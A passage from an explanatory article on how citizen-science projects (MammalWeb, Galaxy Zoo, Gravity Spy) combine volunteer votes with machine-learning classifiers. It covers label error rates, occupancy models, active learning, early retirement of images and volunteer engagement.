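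The test is also a limited guide to other projects because it involved one museum and one classifier, and the researchers applied the rules to labels they already had. Sharpe and colleagues say the museum result needs further study before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

### Why "nothing" is the least reliable label

The first registered volunteer and the classifier agreed on an animal for 2,230 labels, and more than 95% of these were right for every type of animal. The other 1,446 labels they agreed on were "nothing", and fewer than 95% of those were right. That means at least about 70 "nothing" labels were wrong, which is about half of all the errors that the rule let through. The true share could be much higher.

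Volunteers rarely report an animal in an empty photograph, but they often report "nothing" when there is one. One vote for an animal is therefore strong evidence against several votes for "nothing". Sharpe and colleagues suggest that volunteers who see only a blurred shape or part of a body prefer "nothing" to guessing the species. Small mammals are also difficult because ordinary camera traps don't photograph them well. Earlier studies needed nine or ten matching votes to be confident that a sequence was empty, but half of the sequences in this test had six registered votes or fewer.

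Classifiers miss many of the same animals. Conservation AI returns a label only if its confidence is above 0.55, so an animal detected with low confidence may not appear in the results. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested the same UK Mammals model on photographs from a garden survey near Chester Zoo. More than 80% of its "hedgehog" labels were right, but it found fewer than half of the 177 hedgehogs. When the researchers accepted only labels with at least 95% confidence, it found 12%. Retraining on another 2,341 images improved the model, but it still missed many hedgehogs.

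DeepForestVision, a model for African rainforests, has similar trouble. It can miss small animals that move fast at night, such as rodents, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026).

Experts miss animals too. In a Spanish study, a machine-learning detector found something in 1,357 photographs that experts had labelled empty. The experts looked again and changed 370 of their labels. If MammalWeb's experts also overlooked animals, some of the "nothing" labels that counted as correct in the test were wrong, and the true error rate is higher than the published one.

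A detector that only finds animals, without naming them, could partly remedy the problem in the Spanish example, because it makes somewhat different mistakes from a person looking at a dark photograph. MammalWeb has since added MegaDetector, a widely used model of this kind. The project could send a photograph back for another look whenever a volunteer marks it "nothing" but the detector finds something.

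Until a project has tested such a check, it is safer to accept animal labels when volunteer and machine agree, but keep collecting votes on sequences labelled "nothing". Only 46% of the sequences would then leave circulation after one vote, and the project would need about 60% of its usual number of votes instead of a third.

Requiring agreement also excludes some species more than others. A hare can never get an agreed label, because the classifier has no label for hares, and most hedgehogs in gardens like those in the Chester survey wouldn't get one either. If a volunteer recognises the animal, the disagreement sends it to review and the record isn't lost. But a researcher who analysed only the agreed labels would find no hares and too few hedgehogs, a species whose numbers are falling in Britain.

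### What label errors do to maps of where species live

Ecologists often use these labels to estimate where a species lives, and one mislabeled photograph does not necessarily affect the result. They usually fit an occupancy model, which estimates the probability ψ that a species uses a site and the probability *p* that one survey of an occupied site detects it. A survey here can be one or more days of photographs from one camera.

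Repeated surveys help distinguish a species that is absent from one that is present but undetected. If a species is present and each survey has probability *p* of detecting it, the chance that *J* surveys all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*J*. When foxes appear in only two of five surveys at the sites where they are known to live, the model estimates that foxes probably also live at some sites where no survey found them.

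The standard model allows for missed animals but assumes that every reported animal was really there. Suppose a fox passes a camera on five days and the classifier misses it 40% of the time. The chance of missing it on all five days is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose a camera in a place without foxes takes 200 photographs of other things, and the classifier mistakes 1% of them for a fox. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false report of a fox is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and one false report is enough for the model to treat the site as occupied.

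Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, measured this effect in Doñana National Park in Spain, the source of the 370 corrected labels. They used 51,588 photographs from 35 cameras, with labels from experts, Zooniverse volunteers and two classifiers. They had trained one classifier, EfficientNet, mostly on photographs from their own study area. The other, DeepFaune, is a general model that first finds the animal and then classifies that part of the image. The volunteers worked without the classifiers, so the study compared people with machines but did not test agreement between them.

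The classifiers found more of the animals in several groups, especially at night, but the volunteers' labels were more often right. The team then fitted occupancy models to 30 days of each set of labels. The table shows the median estimated occupancy across the park for three groups of animals.

| Animal | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
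| Badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

All the methods gave nearly the same result for deer, which live almost everywhere in the park and appear in about 13,000 of the photographs. Rabbits and hares appear in only 439, so mislabeling even a small share of the other photographs as rabbits can make rabbits seem present at many sites where there are none. This error could be serious in Doñana because the endangered Iberian lynx depends on rabbits, and the DeepFaune estimate makes its prey seem three times as widespread as it is.

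Santoro and colleagues simulated surveys at 200 sites to separate the effects of precision and recall. They varied how common the species was and how easy it was to detect, then added labelling errors until precision and recall fell as low as 50%. Precision had by far the strongest influence on the error in the occupancy estimates, with more than 20 times the effect of recall. When precision was low, making the species easier to detect increased the error, because false detections rose along with true ones.

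### Why another study found unreviewed labels good enough

A 2026 study led by the ecologist Daniel Thornton reached a more favourable conclusion about machine labels. According to Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, the team used SpeciesNet, a general classifier from Google, to label hundreds of thousands to millions of photographs without human review. The photographs came from Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. The team then compared occupancy models built on these labels with models built on expert labels.

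The results matched in roughly 85–90% of cases, across measures such as where animals occur and which features of the environment influence them. People had usually taken six or seven months to label and check the images, while the automatic process took days. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) recommends the method particularly for large monitoring programmes that need quick decisions.

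The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that machine labels work for common animals and can fail for rare ones. Thornton's team studied a small subset of the species a camera might photograph, and Washington State University notes that very rare and easily confused species remain a problem. In Doñana, the errors were largest for rabbits and hares, which were scarce in the photographs.

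The two teams also tested the labels somewhat differently. Thornton's team gave weight to whether a model recovered the same relationships, such as a species becoming more common at higher elevations. Santoro and colleagues compared the estimated probabilities across the park. A model can get the direction of a relationship right while putting the species at too many sites.

Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, provide some evidence that the first test is easier to pass. They analysed 25 common species in a large camera-trap dataset, using a model that treats SpeciesNet's scores as uncertain evidence instead of definite sightings. For the median species, the conclusions about environmental effects matched those from fully expert-labelled data before anyone had reviewed any labels, although counting "no clear effect" as a conclusion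 made matches easier to get. The occupancy estimates needed 50 expert checks to come within five percentage points, on average.

The accuracy of unreviewed labels also depends on how well the classifier recognizes the local animals. *Which camera-trap images to review* (Tabak, 2026) tested SpeciesNet on four surveys in the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Where the classifier recognized the local wildlife well, occupancy estimates from its unreviewed labels differed from those of a full human review by an average of 6 to 12 percentage points. In Malawi, the average difference was 24 points. The classifier also missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope, and repeated surveys can't correct for a species that a classifier never identifies.

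Part of the bias in Doñana may come from the confidence threshold, which Santoro and colleagues set at 0.25, the lowest value DeepFaune allows. A higher threshold would have discarded more of the false rabbit labels, along with some correct ones. The team's simulation suggests that this trade-off is usually worthwhile. But filtering can remove too many correct labels, as it did with the Chester hedgehogs.

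### Which labels to check

By this reasoning, the errors that remain in MammalWeb's agreed labels are mostly the less harmful ones, missed animals. When volunteer and machine agree, animal labels have a precision above 95%. Occupancy models can make up for many missed animals if they pass the camera again, but not for an animal that is missed every time, such as a mouse too small for the camera to show clearly.

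A precision of 95% may still be too low for a rare species. Suppose 20 of 50 schools have hedgehogs, and the project accepts 200 hedgehog labels, of which 10 are wrong. The wrong labels add at most one false site if they all come from the same school, but if they come from 10 different schools without hedgehogs, they raise the share of schools that seem to have hedgehogs from 40% to 60%. The accuracy of that share depends on whether each site has at least one correct label, which overall precision doesn't measure.

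Tabak therefore proposes checking sites instead of photographs. A reviewer first looks at two sequences per camera, which helps find species the classifier doesn't know. The reviewer then checks the classifier's most confident label for each species at each site in each week, and the project retrains a model on the results after every round. Once a species has one confirmed photograph from a site in a given week, more photographs from that site and week add nothing to the occupancy model for that species.

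In simulations, this procedure came within an average of four percentage points of a full review after people had looked at 15–27% of the images. It also recovered the Canada lynx. Reviewing a random 25% of the images and counting only those gave errors of 16 to 24 points, worse than using SpeciesNet's unreviewed labels in places represented in its training data. Checking the labels with the lowest confidence first did little better than checking at random. Those photographs are the most likely to be mislabelled, but many show animals already recorded in other photographs from the same site.

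Haucke and colleagues choose photographs by calculating which check would most reduce the uncertainty in the occupancy model. They estimate that an expert would need 3.5 hours per species instead of 125.

Both studies simulated the review by revealing existing expert labels, so their reviewers never made a mistake. Volunteers would make some, and a single wrong confirmation would record a species at a site for a whole week. A project using volunteers could collect several blind votes on each sighting of a rare species, because it would have far fewer photographs to check.

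## Galaxy Zoo: sending volunteers the images a model is unsure of

Tabak and Haucke's team looked for the photographs whose review would most improve a map of where animals live. Galaxy Zoo, the Zooniverse project that sorts galaxies by shape, instead has volunteers label the images that should most improve its classifier, and the classifier labels the rest.

Volunteers answer a series of questions about each image. They first say whether the galaxy looks smooth or has features. Those who choose "featured" then answer questions about details such as spiral arms or a bar (a straight band of stars across the centre). The project publishes the share of votes for each answer. If 24 of 40 volunteers choose "featured", the share is 60%, and researchers can decide whether that is high enough for their study.

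Collecting 40 votes per galaxy is slow. Galaxy Zoo 2, an early edition, took 14 months and about 60 million responses to cover 304,122 galaxies. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 314,000 galaxies from a newer survey would have taken around eight years at the volunteers' pace at the time.

An early attempt to reduce the number of votes needed used an algorithm called SWAP, which weights volunteers' votes and stops collecting them once a label is certain enough. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (Beck and colleagues, 2018) replayed the Galaxy Zoo 2 votes through SWAP and found that it made classification four to five times faster. With a simple machine-learning model sharing the work, classification was at least eight times faster and needed almost ten times less human effort. But the model learned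 only from galaxies with a clear label, not from the many on which volunteers disagreed.

### Predicting how volunteers would vote

Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, built a model that could also learn from split votes. They assumed that some fraction ρ of all possible volunteers would choose "featured" for a given image. If *N* volunteers look at it, the chance that exactly *k* of them choose "featured" follows the binomial distribution:

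P(*k*) = [*N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!)] ρ^*k* (1 − ρ)^(*N* − *k*)

A neural network estimates ρ from the image, and training adjusts the network to make the actual votes as likely as possible. A galaxy with three "featured" votes out of five still contributes to training, but less than one with 24 out of 40, because three out of five is compatible with a wider range of values for ρ.

The team also needed to know how far to trust each estimate. Training many networks and comparing them would have taken a lot of computing, so they used a shortcut called dropout, which switches off a random set of the network's units before each prediction. Each random set produces a slightly different version of the model, and the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain the model is.

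The resulting model was still somewhat overconfident. On the question about bars, its uncertainty estimates implied that its predicted vote share would be within 20 percentage points of the volunteers' share for 2,320 of 2,500 test galaxies, but only 2,075 predictions were that close. Without dropout, the overconfidence was about twice as large.

### Choosing the images that teach the most

The team ranked images by mutual information. This measures how much the volunteers' votes on an image should reveal about which versions of the model are right:

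I[*k*, *w*] = H[⟨Bin(*k* | *f*ʷ(*x*), *N*)⟩] − ⟨H[Bin(*k* | *f*ʷ(*x*), *N*)]⟩

*x* is the image, *w* stands for the internal settings of one version of the model, and *f*ʷ(*x*) is that version's estimate of ρ. Bin gives the predicted probability of each possible vote count, and the angle brackets mean an average over all versions. H is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain. The score is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions.

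Suppose only one volunteer will look at each image. For galaxy A, every version of the model predicts a 50% chance of "featured". The averaged prediction and each separate prediction have the same entropy, 1 bit, so the score is zero. People may well disagree about galaxy A, but all the versions already predict this disagreement.

For galaxy B, half the versions predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 bits. A vote on galaxy B is useful because it will be strong evidence against half of the versions. The method therefore selects images on which the versions confidently disagree and skips those that are simply ambiguous.

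The team tested the method by replaying old votes, starting with a few hundred random galaxies and adding more in batches. On the smooth-or-featured question, the model needed 256 added galaxies to reach a given accuracy with selection by mutual information and 640 with random selection. For bars, the figures were 1,280 and 2,048. These were the largest reductions at any point in the test. The two methods performed roughly equally with about 3,000 galaxies for the first question or 6,000 for bars, so choosing galaxies by mutual information helps most when labels are scarce.

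Galaxy Zoo began using the method in June 2019 on images from DECaLS, a survey that uses a telescope in Chile. Each round had four steps:

1. The team retrained the model on all galaxies that had a full set of votes.
2. The model scored a random 32,768 of the remaining galaxies.
3. The team uploaded the 1,000 galaxies with the highest scores.
4. Volunteers gave each of these about 40 votes, which took one to four weeks.

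Scoring a random subset saved computing time. It also left out some of the strangest images, which tended to score highest but might have been too unusual for the model to learn from.

The team uploaded only 6,939 galaxies in this way. Most of the reduction in volunteers' work came from collecting about five votes instead of 40 on some 174,000 other galaxies, which spared them roughly six million votes. The model then predicted vote shares for all 314,000 galaxies, about as accurately as a panel of 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question.

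### Savings in the latest surveys

*Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition that used a simpler rule. It ran from October 2022 to May 2023 on 47,347 images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. Volunteers gave the first 16,671 images at least 40 votes each, and the team used those votes to adapt Zoobot, the successor to the 2019 model. For the other 30,676 images, the system withdrew a galaxy from volunteers once Zoobot was 90% confident that fewer than 20% of them would call it featured. The team retrained Zoobot every week, and an image could return to volunteers if Zoobot's prediction for it changed.

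The system retired 77.8% of the images in the second batch early, half of them after four votes or fewer. The average number of votes per image fell from 40 to 14, so the same number of votes covered about 2.9 times as many images. Measured in days, the work went 2.4 times faster, although fewer volunteers were taking part by then. Early tests had suggested it would go about five times faster.

Galaxy Zoo has used machine predictions most extensively for Euclid, the European Space Agency's space telescope. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, used Zoobot to describe the shapes of about 380,000 galaxies in the mission's first quick release. According to Romelli and colleagues (2025), in *From images to multiwavelength catalogues*, the model had already been trained on 820,000 images and over 100 million votes from earlier editions of Galaxy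 Zoo. Volunteers added 1.56 million annotations of Euclid images in a one-month campaign and 2.9 million in all. The catalogue was ready in weeks, whereas earlier ones took three and a half to five years.

For Euclid, the team spread the images shown to volunteers evenly across the survey area and asked for only five votes on nearly all of them. They expected the model to learn more from many galaxies with a few votes each than from fewer galaxies with 40 votes each.

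The volunteers looked at images from a different part of the survey, because the model had to be ready before the release. Every shape in the catalogue is therefore a prediction. Nearly all Euclid galaxy shapes will continue to be predictions, since the telescope should eventually show detailed shapes for about 100 million galaxies, and people have looked at fewer than two million in 15 years of Galaxy Zoo projects.

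### Errors that never reach a person

Choosing images by the model's uncertainty leaves out its confident errors. Suppose galaxy C has faint spiral arms, but every version of the model predicts only a 5% chance of "featured". Both terms of the formula are then 0.29 bits, and the score is zero. An ordinary smooth galaxy with the same predictions also scores zero, so the method would not prioritize either one for volunteers. The Cosmic Dawn rule could also retire galaxy C. In that edition, 528 galaxies left circulation before any volunteer saw them.

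To find such errors, a project has to show people some images regardless of what the model predicts. Walmsley and Huertas-Company's team did this for Euclid, collecting 25 votes on each of 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies. When more than 80% of volunteers gave the same answer, Zoobot's answer matched theirs at least 95% of the time on all 13 questions, and over 99% of the time on seven of them. Its predicted vote shares were typically within 10 percentage points of the real ones. The average error was 4 points for edge-on discs but 17 for galaxies with two spiral arms.

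Zoobot agreed with volunteers less often on ambiguous galaxies, partly by chance. If 45% of all volunteers would call a galaxy featured, a panel of 25 will produce a "featured" majority about 31% of the time. The team allowed for this by simulating a perfect model. Zoobot did somewhat worse, mainly because it was slightly too likely to predict "featured".

The sample covers only the brighter and larger galaxies. The catalogue also includes 184,395 fainter or smaller galaxies of a kind that volunteers never saw. Experts looked at some of the predictions for these galaxies and thought they were about as good as the rest, but Walmsley and colleagues make no claim about their accuracy.

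A sample of 3,500 is also small compared with the full survey. At the usual 95% confidence level, an error that never appeared in the sample could still affect about one galaxy in 1,200, or more than 80,000 of Euclid's 100 million.

The Cosmic Dawn results are harder to interpret. Zoobot matched the volunteers on 100% of clear cases for the smooth-or-featured question, but Pearson and colleagues point out that they tested it on images it had trained on. They also used only images with at least 40 votes, which excluded images retired early. On the question about merging galaxies, accuracy rounded to 100%, but recall averaged across the possible answers was 67%. As with the Serengeti's rare animals, a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many cases.

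The few votes on the retired images give a rough idea of how often the model was wrong about them. Of those with fewer than five votes, 3% had a majority for "featured", contrary to Zoobot's prediction. Some of these majorities must be due to chance, since a single vote could be enough. A random sample of retired images with 40 votes each would give a much better estimate.

Even that sample would only compare the model with volunteers, who can be wrong too. Distant galaxies look blurred, so people tend to call them smooth, and a model trained on their votes does the same. Cosmic Dawn volunteers also had trouble telling faint stars from round galaxies, and Zoobot learned from those votes. Pearson and colleagues checked the volunteers independently, using software that measures how light is distributed in an image. Galaxies that most volunteers called round were on average 84% as wide as they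 were long, compared with 24% for those they called cigar-shaped. This supports the votes on simple shapes, but it can't show whether volunteers were right about faint arms or merging galaxies.

### Looking again for gravitational lenses

The system can also miss rare objects even when the model's predictions are correct. Zoobot wasn't trained to predict volunteers' answers to the question about rare features, such as gravitational lenses. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant one, often into an arc. Zoobot could correctly predict that volunteers would call a galaxy smooth, and the system would then retire the image even if it showed an arc beside the galaxy.

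Early retirement also made lenses harder to find in the volunteers' answers. The team treated an image as a possible lens if at least six people had ticked that option, so an image retired after four votes could not qualify.

Near the end of the project, the team used the Zooniverse phone app to show volunteers 22,587 of the images that lacked a full set of votes. Volunteers swiped to say whether each one contained a lens. Experts then examined the candidates from all sources and accepted 57 as lenses, 51 of them new.

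| How volunteers found the lenses | Lenses found | Found in no other way |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo's main questions | 23 | 2 |
| Tags on the discussion boards | 34 | 11 |
| Second look in the phone app | 23 | 21 |

Without the second look, the project would have missed 21 of the 57 lenses, or 37%. Some of the 57 may not be lenses, since the experts gave 27 of them the lowest of three grades.

The app retired an image after six votes if all were "no", and otherwise after ten. The second look therefore took about 136,000 to 226,000 votes, or 17–28% of the votes saved by early retirement. Most of the saving remained, especially since a swipe is much quicker than answering a full series of questions.

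A random sample would have been a poor way to find these lenses. Euclid's November 2026 release covers more than 900 million galaxies and around 15,000 lens candidates (Panyos, 2026, *Euclid mission lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map*). That is about one candidate per 60,000 galaxies, so a random sample of 3,500 galaxies would have only about a 6% chance of containing one. Random samples are useful for measuring common errors, but a project has to search for rare objects separately. Volunteers still help with that search, and astronomers, the public and AI all contributed to the new lens catalogue, according to Euclid UK's *UK astronomers help Euclid capture our sharpest ever panoramas of the Universe*.

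### When the machine's answer is in plain view

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers vote without seeing Zoobot's prediction. In a 2026 project led by Patrick Treuthardt of the North Carolina Museum of Natural Sciences, volunteers instead review colour-coded maps of spiral arms drawn by software (Weston 2026, *Weird Science*), and their work helps train an AI system.

With this arrangement, volunteers can catch errors that Galaxy Zoo's selection would miss because the software was confident. For example, a volunteer may notice that the software has drawn an arm through a star in front of the galaxy. Judging a finished map should also be faster than tracing the arms by hand.

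Volunteers may accept a map because it looks plausible. A coloured line over a faint smudge can make the smudge look like an arm, while a missed arm, like an animal missed by the model in MAIA's seabed images, has no mark to prompt a check. The spiral-arm team could measure this effect by asking some volunteers to trace the same galaxies without the maps, or by adding a few maps with known mistakes.

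### Whether harder images keep volunteers interested

Taking away the easy galaxies leaves volunteers with more varied but also more difficult images. In *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, Segal, Gal and colleagues (2022) studied how people responded, using a 116-day experiment on Galaxy Zoo in 2019 with 4,971 volunteers.

New volunteers chose between two versions of the project. The classic version showed galaxies in sequence. The enhanced version added software agents that prioritized galaxies that were hard for the model to classify and showed some volunteers a message at the start of each session. The researchers randomly divided the people who chose the enhanced version into five groups of about 890. Four groups each got a different message about people and machines working together, and the fifth got none. The most effective message said that computers were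 classifying the easy galaxies and that the project needed people for the hard ones.

| Version | Classifications per volunteer | Sessions per volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 19.48 | 1.47 |
| Enhanced, no message | 36.00 | 3.08 |
| Enhanced, "hard ones" message | 46.36 | 4.12 |

Volunteers on the enhanced version did more overall because they came back more often. They did no more per session, but they spent longer on each galaxy. The researchers had no gold standard to test against, so they compared each group's votes with votes from the previous year. They found no significant difference in how closely the groups matched those earlier votes.

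Volunteers chose their own version, so those who picked the enhanced one may have been keener from the start. To account for this, the researchers compared volunteers who had behaved similarly within their sessions. After that, the difference in sessions between the classic version and the enhanced version without a message was no longer statistically significant. Volunteers who got the "hard ones" message still came back more often. So there is little evidence that harder images alone bring people back, but they don't seem to have driven people away either.

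The evidence for the message is stronger because the researchers assigned messages at random. However, they excluded 456 people who had opted out of messages. The group without a message had nothing to opt out of, so the exclusion may have removed less enthusiastic people from the message groups only.

Another message told volunteers that a computer had already classified the galaxies but could be wrong. People who saw it didn't classify significantly more galaxies than people who saw no message. Segal and colleagues suggest that the "hard ones" message worked because it offered volunteers a chance to contribute something a machine couldn't. If so, volunteers may be harder to keep in projects that ask them to check a machine's answers.

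Other projects offer weaker evidence that filtering helps. Backyard Worlds: Planet 9 asks volunteers to search telescope images for faint moving objects. A sister project that uses a model to select the most promising patches of sky received nearly three times as many classifications in six months, according to Cooper's *In the Zooniverse, AI can’t take the citizen out of citizen science* (2025). But it launched six years later and displays the images differently, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

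In Cosmic Dawn, the busiest 18% of logged-in volunteers did 80% of the logged-in work, while in an earlier edition of similar size, the busiest 9% did that much. Pearson and colleagues think volunteers may have shared the work more widely because the images were more interesting. But the 18% figure covers the whole project, including the months before Zoobot began removing images, and the earlier edition had about ten times as many volunteers.

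Difficult images may be more of a problem for beginners. Lucy Fortson, a co-founder of Zooniverse, told Cooper that some volunteers may leave if they start with a hard task, and suggested that a model could coach them. Gravity Spy, a project on noise in gravitational-wave detectors, uses a model to train its volunteers, some of whom have since found new classes of noise.

### What volunteers want to know

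What a project tells volunteers about its use of AI may also affect whether they stay. Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025) reported that volunteers had raised concerns on the platform's message boards about ownership, agency, transparency and trust. The Zooniverse team then held four workshops and sent a survey to its entire email list before each one.

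The first survey, on transparency, drew over 1,000 responses. People differed widely in how they felt about AI and how much they knew about it, and many asked for clearer definitions. The second drew over 1,400 responses. Respondents were mainly concerned about damage to data quality, but also raised environmental impact and privacy. Most thought volunteers should never use AI to help with their own classifications, or should use it only for very specific tasks. Very few said they had used it for this. In the third survey, which drew over 1,300 responses, attitudes ranged from excitement to outright mistrust.

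Burgess and Blickhan explain that the surveys were meant to guide the workshops and weren't a formal study of opinion. The people who replied may also have had stronger views than those who didn't. The results are better evidence of what worries volunteers than of how many are worried.

In its AI Ethics Framework, published in September 2026, Zooniverse asks every project team that uses AI or machine learning to be ready to answer the "5 W's" about it (who, what, when, where and why). It also emphasises letting people choose whether to take part in a project that uses AI. Segal and colleagues had offered Galaxy Zoo volunteers a similar choice in 2019.

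Galaxy Zoo could easily tell volunteers that a model selects their images, and which images it removes. Volunteers who worry about data quality would probably also want to know how often the model is wrong about the galaxies it removes.

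## Gravity Spy: a model that sorts detector noise and trains its volunteers

Galaxy Zoo chooses images mainly to improve its model. Gravity Spy, another Zooniverse project, also chooses them to train its volunteers. Beginners get images that the model labels with high confidence, and more experienced volunteers get the uncertain ones.

The images show noise in LIGO, a pair of detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. LIGO looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as merging black holes. These waves change the length of its four-kilometre arms by much less than the width of a proton, and detectors sensitive enough to measure that are also disturbed by passing trains and thunderstorms. Physicists call short bursts of noise glitches. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Gravity Spy* that the project collected more than 1.4 million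 glitches from 2015 to 2020, about one for every minute of observing. Over the same period, LIGO and its partner Virgo found nearly 100 candidate gravitational waves.

Volunteers see each glitch as a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and colour showing energy. A "Blip" looks like a teardrop, a "Whistle" looks like a V or W, and "Scattered Light", caused by stray laser light, looks like a row of arches. Sorting glitches by shape helps researchers find their causes. During LIGO's third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020, researchers linked Scattered Light to movement in the system that suspends the mirrors. Engineers reduced the movement, and these glitches became much rarer.

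### From detector to retired label

Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues (2016), in *Gravity Spy*, described the original design:

1. Software finds moments of unusual energy and makes four spectrograms of each, covering between half a second and four seconds.
2. A neural network gives the glitch a confidence score for every class on its list. The class with the highest score becomes the machine's label.
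3. Glitches with high scores go to beginners, and less certain ones go to more advanced volunteers.
4. The system combines the volunteers' votes with the model's scores and retires the image once one class passes a set threshold. If none does after a certain number of votes, the image moves up a level.
5. Retired images join the training data for the next version of the model.

In the first version, beginners chose between Blip, Whistle and "None of the Above". Later levels offered six, ten and finally twenty options. At first, 40% of a beginner's images came from a gold-standard set that experts had already labeled, and the site immediately told the volunteer whether their answer matched. The share of gold-standard images fell as the volunteer's answers improved.

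The screen shows the spectrogram and the menu but not the model's label. But as in Snapshot Safari, volunteers can partly guess the label, because the beginners' level contains only glitches that the model has classified with high confidence as Blips or Whistles.

### How many votes overturn a confident model

The usual way to combine a model's score with votes is Bayes' rule. It starts with the model's score for each class and multiplies it by the chance that each volunteer would have voted that way if the class were correct:

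P(*c* | votes) ∝ *p*(*c*) × P(vote 1 | *c*) × P(vote 2 | *c*) × …

Here *p*(*c*) is the model's score for class *c*. The other terms can come from a confusion matrix, a table that records how often a volunteer gives each answer to each kind of glitch. If a volunteer has seen 50 Blips in the gold standard and called 45 of them Blips, the chance that they will call a real Blip a "Blip" is 90%.

Suppose Blip and Whistle are the only two classes, and the model is 99% confident that a Blip is a Whistle. Two volunteers, each right 90% of the time on both classes, vote "Blip":

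- Whistle: 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099
- Blip: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081

Dividing each by their sum gives 55% for Whistle and 45% for Blip, so the wrong label is still more likely after two correct votes. A third correct vote raises Blip to 88%, and a fourth raises it to 98.5%. If the project retires images at 95%, this image needs four correct votes in a row. If the first volunteer instead votes "Whistle" by mistake, the probability of Whistle rises to 99.9%.

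This table shows how many volunteers must agree on the right answer before it overtakes the model's wrong one.

| Model's confidence in the wrong class | Volunteers right 90% of the time | Volunteers right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 3 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 4 | 9 |

The rule works well if the model's scores are calibrated. If labels with a score of 99% are right only 90% of the time, the rule requires one extra vote from good volunteers and three extra from weaker ones. It also depends on volunteers making their mistakes independently.

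The formula in the 2016 paper adds the two sources instead of multiplying them, although the paper calls the model's scores "priors", the term for starting beliefs in Bayes' rule. The formula calculates a probability for each class from the votes and, in effect, averages that with the model's score. In the example, Blip still overtakes Whistle at the third vote, but with only 50.4%. However many people vote "Blip", the average can't rise above 50.5%, so the image never reaches a high threshold and moves on to more advanced volunteers. This is slower than Bayes' rule but safer, if the first volunteers disagree with the model.

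The team also designed a fully Bayesian system that would have rated volunteers and decided labels at the same time. In simulations it needed fewer votes than the existing system. But the team never introduced it because the machine-learning model was occasionally wrong with high confidence, Zevin and colleagues explain in their 2023 review. If the model confidently labelled a Blip as a Whistle, a volunteer who correctly called it a Blip would have lost credit for missing a Whistle and might have been stuck at a low level. For the same reason, the project dropped a plan to promote volunteers partly on their agreement with confident machine labels, and uses expert-labelled images instead.

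### Testing the training

*Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the gradual introduction helps. In late 2016, the researchers randomly assigned new volunteers either to the normal levels or to a version that offered the full menu from the start. They measured accuracy on gold-standard images, which only some of the volunteers saw.

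| | Guided training | Full menu from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers recorded | 246 | 140 |
| Classified at least one image | 222 | 99 |
| Saw gold-standard images | 115 | 46 |
| Accuracy at all levels | 90% | 54% |
| Accuracy with the full menu | 56% (15 people) | 46% (45 people) |
| Average number of classifications | 228 | 121 |

The paper's running text gives the overall accuracies as 95% and 60%, but the gap is about the same. Most of the gap is probably due to an easier task, since many of the guided volunteers were choosing between three options, while the unguided volunteers had about twenty.

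With the full menu, the difference shrinks to 10 points. Even this may not be due to the training. Guided volunteers had to pass several lower levels before they saw the full menu, and only 30 of the 222 got that far, so the comparison is between those 30 and nearly everyone in the other group. Giving both groups the same test after the same amount of practice would have been fairer.

The evidence that guided training keeps people interested is somewhat better. Only 10% of the guided group left without classifying anything, compared with about 30% of the full-menu group. The system didn't record people who left during the tutorial, which was longer for the full-menu group and probably drove more of them away. Jackson's team points out that this should have left the keener volunteers in the full-menu group, so the unrecorded departures can't easily explain why that group did less.

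Most volunteers don't stay long enough to benefit from the later levels. In the 2023 review, volunteers had made an average of 235 classifications, but the median was two.

### How good the labels are

The version of the model for the third observing run correctly classified 98.8% of the examples its developers had held back from training, according to Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization*. Those examples came from the same curated collection as the training data, and every one belonged to a class on the list, so the figure doesn't show how the model performs on new data from the detectors.

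Zevin and colleagues were more critical in their 2023 review. The training labels come from both machine and volunteer classifications, and some are probably wrong. The volunteers' data also contained what the review calls "impurities", and the team had to try several ways of assessing their accuracy. Retraining took longer than planned, partly for this reason and partly because there were few examples of rare glitches. The model was originally designed to retrain itself after every 100 retired images, but in 2023 this was still not fully automatic.

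LIGO's scientists often need labels almost immediately, so they came to rely on the model's labels instead of waiting for the volunteers. A volunteer may therefore correct a label after someone has already used it. The project responded by retiring images faster, using volunteers' votes mainly to retrain the model, and putting more emphasis on discovering new kinds of glitch.

### When the right class isn't on the list

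New glitches appear whenever engineers change the detectors or make them more sensitive. The model can't name a class that it hasn't learned, and its confidence score may give no warning. The last step of the network turns a raw value *z* for each class into a score:

score of class *c* = e^(*z*_c) / Σ e^(*z*_j)

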